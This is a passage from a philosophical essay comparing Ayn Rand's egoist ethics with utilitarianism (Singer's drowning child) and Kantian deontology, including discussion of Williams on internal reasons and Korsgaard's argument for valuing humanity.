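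Rand avoids this difficulty by redefining sacrifice as giving up something one values more for something one values less or not at all. By this definition, a man who spends a fortune to cure the wife he loves isn't making a sacrifice, because she matters more to him than anything else the money could buy. Letting her die and using the money to save ten women who meant nothing to him would be a sacrifice. Rand says altruists would have to tell him to do this, and invites the reader to consider whether their motive is benevolence.

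Rand's general rule is that the time, money or effort a person gives someone, and the risk he takes for them, should be in proportion to how much they matter to his own happiness. A man may give his life for the woman he loves. If he can swim but panics and lets her drown, he is guilty of "treason to himself and to his own values". He should buy food for a starving friend before he buys himself a trivial gadget, and if he would rather have the gadget, he had no business pretending to be a friend.

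Rand thinks strangers deserve respect and good will because of the value they might turn out to have, until they forfeit it. So she thinks a person should help them in an emergency, provided the danger to himself is minimal. If the danger is great, she says, the attempt would be immoral, because only a lack of self-esteem would let him value his life no higher than a random stranger's. He can't expect strangers to take such risks for him either.

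In Rand's view, the help ends when the emergency does. Someone who has pulled his fellow passengers from a shipwreck needn't then rescue them from poverty, ignorance or neurosis, or sail the seas looking for more wrecks. If the man next door is ill and penniless, one may bring him food and medicine or collect money from the neighbours, as an act of good will, but one needn't support him indefinitely. She regards poverty and illness as normal risks of life. People have to plan over years to achieve anything, she argues, and they couldn't do so if every misfortune of others were "a first mortgage" on their lives. She cites the fortunes insurance companies make as evidence that disasters are exceptional.

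The case of the wife and the ten women is the strongest part of the essay. A utilitarian can say that the world is happier if husbands love their wives, and that this husband has good motives, but must still say that he acts wrongly. Few people will agree. Rand's explanation isn't quite right either. She says that only the wife's value to her husband, whose happiness requires her survival, distinguishes her from the ten women, but the wife might have hoped that he would save her for her own sake.

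Rand's definition of sacrifice gives her little basis for objecting to utilitarians. A woman who cares most about the general happiness and gives away her fortune to promote it has given up a lesser value for a greater one, so she seems to have sacrificed nothing. Rand would object that the woman's values aren't rational. Rand may be right, but then we have to know which values are rational before we can tell what counts as a sacrifice.

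### Singer's pond

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the utilitarian Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a small child drowning in it. He says he ought to pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy, because people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He argues that this duty doesn't depend on how far away the victim is or whether other people could help but don't. He concludes that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to save people from famine, perhaps until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others.

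Rand would also save the drowning child, since the child is a stranger in an emergency and the water is shallow. But her reason is less secure than Singer's. Her rule of proportion says that a rescuer should help in proportion to the child's value to his happiness. If he is wearing an expensive suit and will never see the child again, the suit may matter more to him, and saving the child would then be what she calls a sacrifice. She would surely reply that anyone who valued a suit above a child was contemptible. That is true, but the reason seems to be what the child stands to lose.

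Rand also says that a rational man regards life as a common bond among living beings and values other people as members of his own species. A child dying of hunger abroad belongs to that species as much as the child in the pond. Rand can refuse to treat permanent poverty as an emergency, but Singer was writing about refugees who had fled a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal. Those disasters fit her definition of an emergency at least as well as a shipwreck does, so by her own standard Singer's readers had some reason to send money.

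Rand has a much better argument about the limits of help. If Singer's principle is right, a person who has saved one child must keep saving others for as long as he can do so without too great a sacrifice. Over a lifetime, that could leave him no time to build a bridge or learn the cello. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams complained similarly in 1973 that utilitarians threaten the projects and attachments that give people's lives meaning. Mill could answer that most people had the power to help only those around them. The encyclopedia points out that modern charities have made that answer much weaker.

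Singer can reply that a demanding principle may still be true, and that the hungry could lose their lives while the donor loses only his hobbies. But people who believed they could never rest might well burn out or stop listening, so even a utilitarian should leave them room for lives of their own. Rand allows this without having to show that it benefits anyone else. She requires too little of people, though, if a person may ignore a child he could save for the price of a suit.

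### Which foundation is stronger?

The pharmacist with one course of antibiotics needs a standard for deciding which customer should have it. Utilitarianism and Objectivism each give her one in principle, but she can't measure happiness exactly, and Rand's "survival qua man" is no easier to measure. The utilitarian can at least say what would settle the question, whereas Rand's defenders still disagree about whether Rand's standard is staying alive or living well.

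The pharmacist also needs a reason to act on the answer, and here Rand does better. Nearly everyone accepts that their own life and happiness give them reasons to act, while Mill never quite shows why the pharmacist should pay for a stranger's recovery. But Rand's advantage lasts only as long as doing right is good for the pharmacist. When it isn't, the utilitarian can still point to the sick man, whose recovery most people accept as a reason to act, even if nobody can prove that they must accept it.

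Utilitarians clearly have the stronger position when the two customers disagree, because both customers can accept a measure that counts their recoveries equally. That measure would do little to reassure the healthy visitor in the surgeon's waiting room. He wants the surgeon to leave him alone because the organs are his, whether killing him would help five strangers or the surgeon's wife.

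## How does it compare with deontology?

A deontologist can assure the visitor that the surgeon may not kill him, no matter whom it would save, but she has to explain where that prohibition comes from. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known explanation, and Rand loathed it. She called his soul "the ugliest repository of hatred for life, man and reason". Yet Kant, like Rand, based morality on reason and forbade people to use one another as mere tools.

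### A law for any rational being

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from what he takes to be everyone's idea of duty. He argues that if lying is wrong, it is wrong for every rational being, not just humans, so the reason can't depend on human nature or human circumstances. Rand does base ethics on these, including the fact that humans can die. Rational beings who couldn't die would therefore not need Objectivist ethics, but Kant would still expect them to tell the truth.

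He also denies that the reason can lie in what people want. He accepts that everyone wants to be happy, but he thinks nobody can be certain what would make them happy. Someone who wishes for wealth may get worry and envy with it, and someone who wishes for a long life may get "a long misery", as the botanist would if she took her drug. Experience can support advice about diet or thrift, but not commands. And a rule for getting something binds only people who want it, so we are "rid of the precept if we give up the aim".

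If a moral command can't depend on any aim, Kant thinks it can only require people to act on principles fit to be laws for everyone. He calls the principle behind a person's action a maxim. His categorical imperative is to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a universal law.

### The false promise

Kant applies this test to a man who needs money. The man knows that he can't repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to borrow whenever he is short of money and promise to pay it back, although he never will. Kant asks what would happen if everyone short of money did this, as reliably as if it were a law of nature. Lenders would laugh at such promises, so the man couldn't get a loan by making one. His plan works only if other people's promises are generally good. He therefore can't will that everyone follow his maxim, so he is making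 an exception for himself.

A rule utilitarian would object to the general practice because it would destroy happiness. Kant objects that the man can't consistently will both his own plan and a world in which everyone shares it.

Kant also considers prudence as a reason for honesty. A lie may cause more trouble later than it saves now, and since the consequences are hard to foresee, it may be wiser to make a habit of promising only what one means to do. This is close to Rand's argument for acting on principle. Kant answers that this habit rests only on worry about the consequences, and that abandoning it "can sometimes be very advantageous". The bookkeeper's expected gain of $5,800 is an example.

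She also fails his test. She can keep the second payment unnoticed only because customers trust bookkeepers to return such payments. If every bookkeeper kept them, customers would check their invoices and she would have to give the money back.

The test works less well for violence. If everyone with a grudge killed his enemy, life would be terrifying, but killing would still achieve the killer's purpose. A man planning revenge might be unwilling to live in such a world, but that looks more like prudence than a contradiction. The result also depends on how a person describes her maxim. A rule of keeping overpayments only from customers whose names begin with Q would hardly damage anyone's trust. Kantians can fairly reply that the letter Q has nothing to do with why the bookkeeper wants the money.

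Another of Kant's examples resembles a common picture of Objectivists. A man whose life is going well decides not to take anything from others, or even envy them, but not to help them either. Kant admits that the human race could get along on this principle, and better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other whenever they can. But he thinks the man can't will it as a law, because the man may need help himself one day. A tough enough man might accept that risk, so Kant's argument for helping people is weaker than his argument against deceiving them.

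### Persons as ends

Kant restates his principle as the formula of humanity, which requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to choose ends by reasoning.

The word "merely" is important. The pharmacist's customers use her as a means to get medicine, but she agrees to this and gets paid. The lender can't agree to a false promise in this way because he doesn't know it is false. The formula also deals with violence better than the first test, since the visitor hasn't agreed to supply organs and the avenger's enemy hasn't agreed to die.

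In a note to his translation of the *Groundwork*, Allen Wood says that Kant came to rely heavily on this second formula. When Kant later listed ethical duties in detail, he derived only the duty to help others from the idea of universal law and the other fifteen from the worth of humanity. So the theory needs an argument that rational nature has a worth that everybody must respect. Kant says that each person regards his own existence as an end, and that he does so for a reason that holds for every rational being. Rand would accept the first claim but reject the second.

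### Duty and causality

In "Causality Versus Duty" (1970), Rand defines duty as the moral necessity of doing things "for no reason other than obedience to some higher authority", regardless of one's own goals or interests. She calls it an "anti-concept", a term people use to replace a legitimate one, in this case "obligation". She thinks the idea came from religion, and that people later transferred God's supposed authority to parents, the state or mankind. Parents pass the idea on when they tell a child that he must do something simply because he must. The child may grow up unable to tell what the facts require from what other people want.

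Rand replaces duty with causality, by which she means what Aristotle called final causation. A person chooses an end, and the end determines the means. Someone who finds his work discouraging can remind himself of its purpose and ask, "Is it worth it?" If he decides it isn't, he loses only the thing he was working for. A Kantian in the same position, Rand says, forgets the purpose and worries about his own moral worth. She adds that a morality of duty gives no guidance on work, love and friendship, although most of a person's choices concern such things.

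Some of this is shrewd psychology. A medical student who hates medicine but feels she must go on would do well to ask what she is doing it for. But Kant also understood this kind of reason. He says that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the indispensable means within his power. Rand's "you must, if" is his hypothetical imperative, and the two disagree about whether there is any other kind of "must".

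Her definition of duty also doesn't fit Kant. He calls the moral law one we "lay upon ourselves", and he thinks a person can find out what it requires by examining his own maxim. In 1784 he urged readers to have the courage to use their own understanding without another's guidance, advice that fits Rand's own views. A better objection is that Kant never makes clear why a person should care whether his maxim could be a universal law.

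Rand has a similar difficulty with promises. She says a personal promise or agreement is "the only valid, binding obligation", and that keeping promises makes people trust one another and cooperate. But someone who follows causality can ask whether keeping a particular promise is worth it, just as the prudent predator asks whether a particular theft is worth it.

### Kant on the honest man

Rand says that, for Kant, a man who wants to be honest deserves no moral credit, and only a "vicious represser" who longs to lie, cheat and steal but forces himself to be honest out of duty does. She also says that a morality like Kant's makes no distinction between honest work and robbery when a man supports himself for reasons other than duty.

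The claim about robbery is wrong. Kant sets aside all actions contrary to duty, however useful, before he discusses motives, and robbery is contrary to duty. Honest work conforms to duty even if a man does it only for the money.

Kant's own example of an honest man is a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. Kant says we can't conclude from this that he acts from duty, because fair prices are good for business. But this shopkeeper doesn't particularly want to be honest, and is honest because it helps him make money.

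Kant comes closest to Rand's description in a passage about kindness. Some people enjoy making others happy, and Kant says that acting on this inclination deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He then imagines that such a man is so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, but he helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant says this action does have moral worth. Rand is right that Kant gives no moral credit for kindness that comes from inclination alone, and many readers share her dislike of this.

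But the grieving man has no desire to hurt anyone, and Kant doesn't say that wanting to help spoils an action. He says that when a person also wants to do his duty, it is harder to notice whether he acts from duty. That would make no sense if wanting to do it ruled out acting from duty. Kant takes away the man's sympathy to show the motive of duty by itself. He distrusts inclination because it leads to the right action only by luck. For example, a sympathetic guard might let a dangerous prisoner escape.

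Kant's defenders make similar points. Conjectures and Refutations' *Rand on Kant (and positivists)* (2015) gives the example of Ron, who is kind to everyone by nature. He does nothing wrong, because he acts in accordance with duty, even though he doesn't act from it. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that Rand misunderstood the grieving man. It adds that Kant believed in only limited duties of altruism and warned people not to make themselves into worms. Kant even calls securing one's own happiness a duty, at least indirectly, because discontented people are more easily tempted to do wrong. In a Cato Unbound debate, the philosopher Mark White called the cold, rigid Kant a caricature, "much though not all of it due to Ayn Rand".

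Poor scholarship weakened Rand's criticism of Kant. She once wrote that Kant said an action is moral only if a person has no desire to do it and gains nothing from it. Walsh quotes this in *Ayn Rand and the Metaphysics of Kant* and notes that Kant never said it in those words. Champagne (2023), in *Kantian Humility and Randian Hubris?*, is sympathetic to some of her ideas about knowledge but thinks she shouldn't have attacked philosophers she hadn't read carefully.

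A fairer version of Rand's complaint is still defensible. In *How Kant's Flaws Are Misapplied Virtues* (Cato Unbound, 2016), Long grants that Kant arguably downgrades happiness, because he requires people to sacrifice their own interests when duty conflicts with them. Long attributes this to Kant's belief that moral demands had to be unconditional, rather than to malice. Whether any moral demand can be unconditional remains in question.

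### Williams on having a reason

Rand's reasons are easy to understand because they appeal to something a person cares about, but they no longer apply if that person stops caring about it, as the suicide bomber has. Kant's reasons apply either way, but he has to explain why someone who doesn't care about them should act on them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could explain this. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to be motivated to do it by reasoning well from the motives he already has. Williams calls this an internal reason. An external reason would apply to a person whatever his motives.

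For Williams, feeling like doing something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he mistakes for gin. Williams counts loyalties and projects among people's motives, so he doesn't assume that motives are selfish. His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If thinking clearly about what he cares about couldn't lead him to join, Williams says, any claim by his family that he has a reason to do so is "bluff".

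According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), this view sets Williams against Kant, who held that knowing what is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it. If the bookkeeper cares nothing for the customer, and couldn't come to care by thinking harder, Williams would let us call her selfish or dishonest, but not irrational.

Williams's view causes trouble for Rand too. He considers a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. Usually we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. If he really doesn't, and no mistake explains his indifference, Williams says his need gives him no internal reason to take the medicine. Rand could accept that, since she says every "must" has an "if". But on Williams's view, a woman who cares deeply about refugees also has a reason to help them that doesn't depend on her own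 good, and this is harder for Rand to accept. Rand can call the woman's values irrational, but Williams would consider this bluff too, unless something else the woman cares about counts against them.

Kantians have a good reply to Williams, who admits that nobody can set exact limits on what good thinking might lead a person to want. If anyone who thought clearly about making a false promise would no longer want to make it, then everyone has an internal reason not to make one. Williams hasn't ruled this out, but Kantians still have to show that clear thinking would have this effect, starting from something that even an egoist already cares about.

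### Korsgaard's argument

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to do this. Her argument starts much as Rand's does, with a being that can't just follow its instincts and has to choose.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need some idea of who they are. A nurse keeps a patient's secret because she is a nurse, for example. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, meaning a description under which a person values herself.
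3. A person can give up most such identities. The nurse can change careers. But she can't do without any, because she would then have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs a practical identity because she is human, that is, a being who has to act for reasons. If she takes her identities seriously, she must therefore value her own humanity.
5. She must value everyone else's humanity too.

The first four steps resemble Rasmussen's argument from choice, and they are open to Nozick's objection that a condition of value need not itself be valuable. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge quotes Korsgaard's claim that rational nature must be "an end in itself" to explain why anything else is good. Korsgaard has since argued that to value a person just *is* to treat what he chooses as worth having, so someone who trusts her own choices already values herself. This helps her argument,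 but the nurse could trust her judgment about nursing without thinking that her humanity has any special worth.

Korsgaard presents her argument as a new version of Kant's. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant reasoned this way or thought people are special because they confer value on what they choose. But the argument could work even if Kant never made it.

Rand would reject the fifth step. She could agree that the bookkeeper must value her own humanity and that the customer must value his, but she would ask why the bookkeeper must value the customer's. *Valuing humanity*, a discussion of the argument, notes that Korsgaard herself recognises that she needs more than consistency here. Consistency makes me admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, but we could each go on acting only on our own reasons.

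Korsgaard's addition draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. She thinks reasons, like meanings, must be possible to share. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring him, and you will probably feel you owe him an excuse. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise you would resent it and would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. By the same reasoning, you are obliged to stop.

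The analogy with language seems too weak for this conclusion. Reasons are public in that other people can understand them, but it doesn't follow that other people have to act on them. Two bidders at an auction understand why each wants the painting, but neither thinks he should help the other get it. The egoist can say that the bookkeeper understands the customer's reasons in the same way. She may feel uncomfortable if he rings to ask about his money, but that is a fact about her psychology.

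The point about resentment is harder to dismiss. If somebody robbed the bookkeeper, she would say that he had no right to do it, not just that he had misjudged his own interests. Rand encourages her to say so, and Hank Rearden says it at his trial. But if the thief has a reason to respect her claim just because she is a person, then the customer has the same kind of claim on her. To avoid this conclusion, she would have to stop resenting thieves and merely take precautions against them, as she does against burst pipes. So Korsgaard doesn't refute a consistent egoist, but she shows how much he has to give up, which is more than Rand would have wanted.

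### Respect for the wrong reason

Even if Rand could show that wronging others is always bad for the wrongdoer, self-interest would seem to be the wrong reason for not stepping on a man's gouty toe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Badhwar and Long generalise the point, saying that virtues such as justice and charity are responses to the moral standing of other people.

Badhwar and Long criticise Nathaniel Branden on the same grounds. He said that charity comes from identifying with another member of one's species, so that people who revere others "are revering their own life". They answer that the other person's plight prompts charity. Branden's explanation is even less convincing when someone stops to help a dog hit by a car, since the dog belongs to another species.

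Other moral theories have this problem too. Railton (1984) describes a husband, John, who takes special care of his wife because husbands who do so generally make the world better. She might have hoped he did it at least partly for her sake. Rand makes the same point against Kantians when she asks who would want to be loved from duty. She is right. A patient may wish a friend had not visited him in hospital if the friend came only because the moral law required it.

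The usual reply separates a person's motive from what justifies it. People don't fall in love by calculating the benefits, but a person can still be glad to be someone who loves, because such people live better. In the same way, the egoist can say that a good person avoids stepping on someone's toe because it would hurt them, and that self-interest only explains why she should be that kind of person. Defenders of Aristotelian ethics face a similar charge of self-absorption, and D'Souza (2017) discusses several of their answers. Julia Annas holds that a person may start by asking how to live well but comes to respond directly to others as she grows in virtue. Mark LeBar distinguishes the standpoint from which we decide what sort of people to be from the one we take when dealing with others. From the second, other people's claims give us reasons without reference to our own good.

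This is a good answer to the charge that egoists must be cold, since a woman who became kind because it made her life better may be just as kind as anyone else. It defends egoism less well, because the objection is also about what makes the act wrong. If only her own good justifies her respect for the man with gout, she has no justification for respecting him when it does her no good, however sincere her respect is.

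The bookkeeper also can't easily keep her motive separate from its justification once she knows about both. Korsgaard raises this problem for Hume by imagining a lawyer whose client has left a fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She feels it would be wrong to destroy the later will, but believes she feels this only because such acts usually do harm. Since this one would do good, she has grounds for ignoring the feeling. A bookkeeper who values honesty because honest people usually live better is in the same position when she notices the second payment.

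### The same words on different grounds

Rand and Kant sound most alike when they write that every person is an end in himself. According to Walsh, Objectivists usually answer that Kant's words, read in the context of his whole philosophy, mean something different and less admirable. They are right that the meanings differ. Rand means first of all that a person's own life is his highest purpose, while Kant means that each person has a worth that everybody must respect. Rand has trouble explaining why others must respect a person's life, as Huemer's dilemma shows, and Kant has trouble explaining what gives people their worth. The strand in Rand's theory of rights that Mack calls deontic is closer to Kant's meaning than to her own egoism.

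So they agree about many cases but not all. Both condemn the surgeon, the false promise and the man who neglects his talents. But Kant thinks that even someone who is comfortable and would rather enjoy himself has a duty to develop his talents. He forbids suicide to escape misery, whereas Rand lets people choose whether to live. In a 1797 essay, Kant notoriously said that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Smith would allow that lie, like the householder's lie to the burglar.

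Even when Rand and Kant give the same advice, they give different reasons for it. Suppose the pharmacist is about to close her shop for good and move abroad, and a rich man who isn't very ill offers her ten times the usual price for the antibiotic she has promised to the customer coming at noon. Rand and Kant would both tell her to keep it for the customer. Rand would have to say that breaking her word would harm her, although she will never see anyone in the town again. Kant would say that the customer is relying on her, which is just as true if she leaves the country that evening. But Kant still has to show why this gives her a reason to keep her promise if she doesn't care what happens to the customer.
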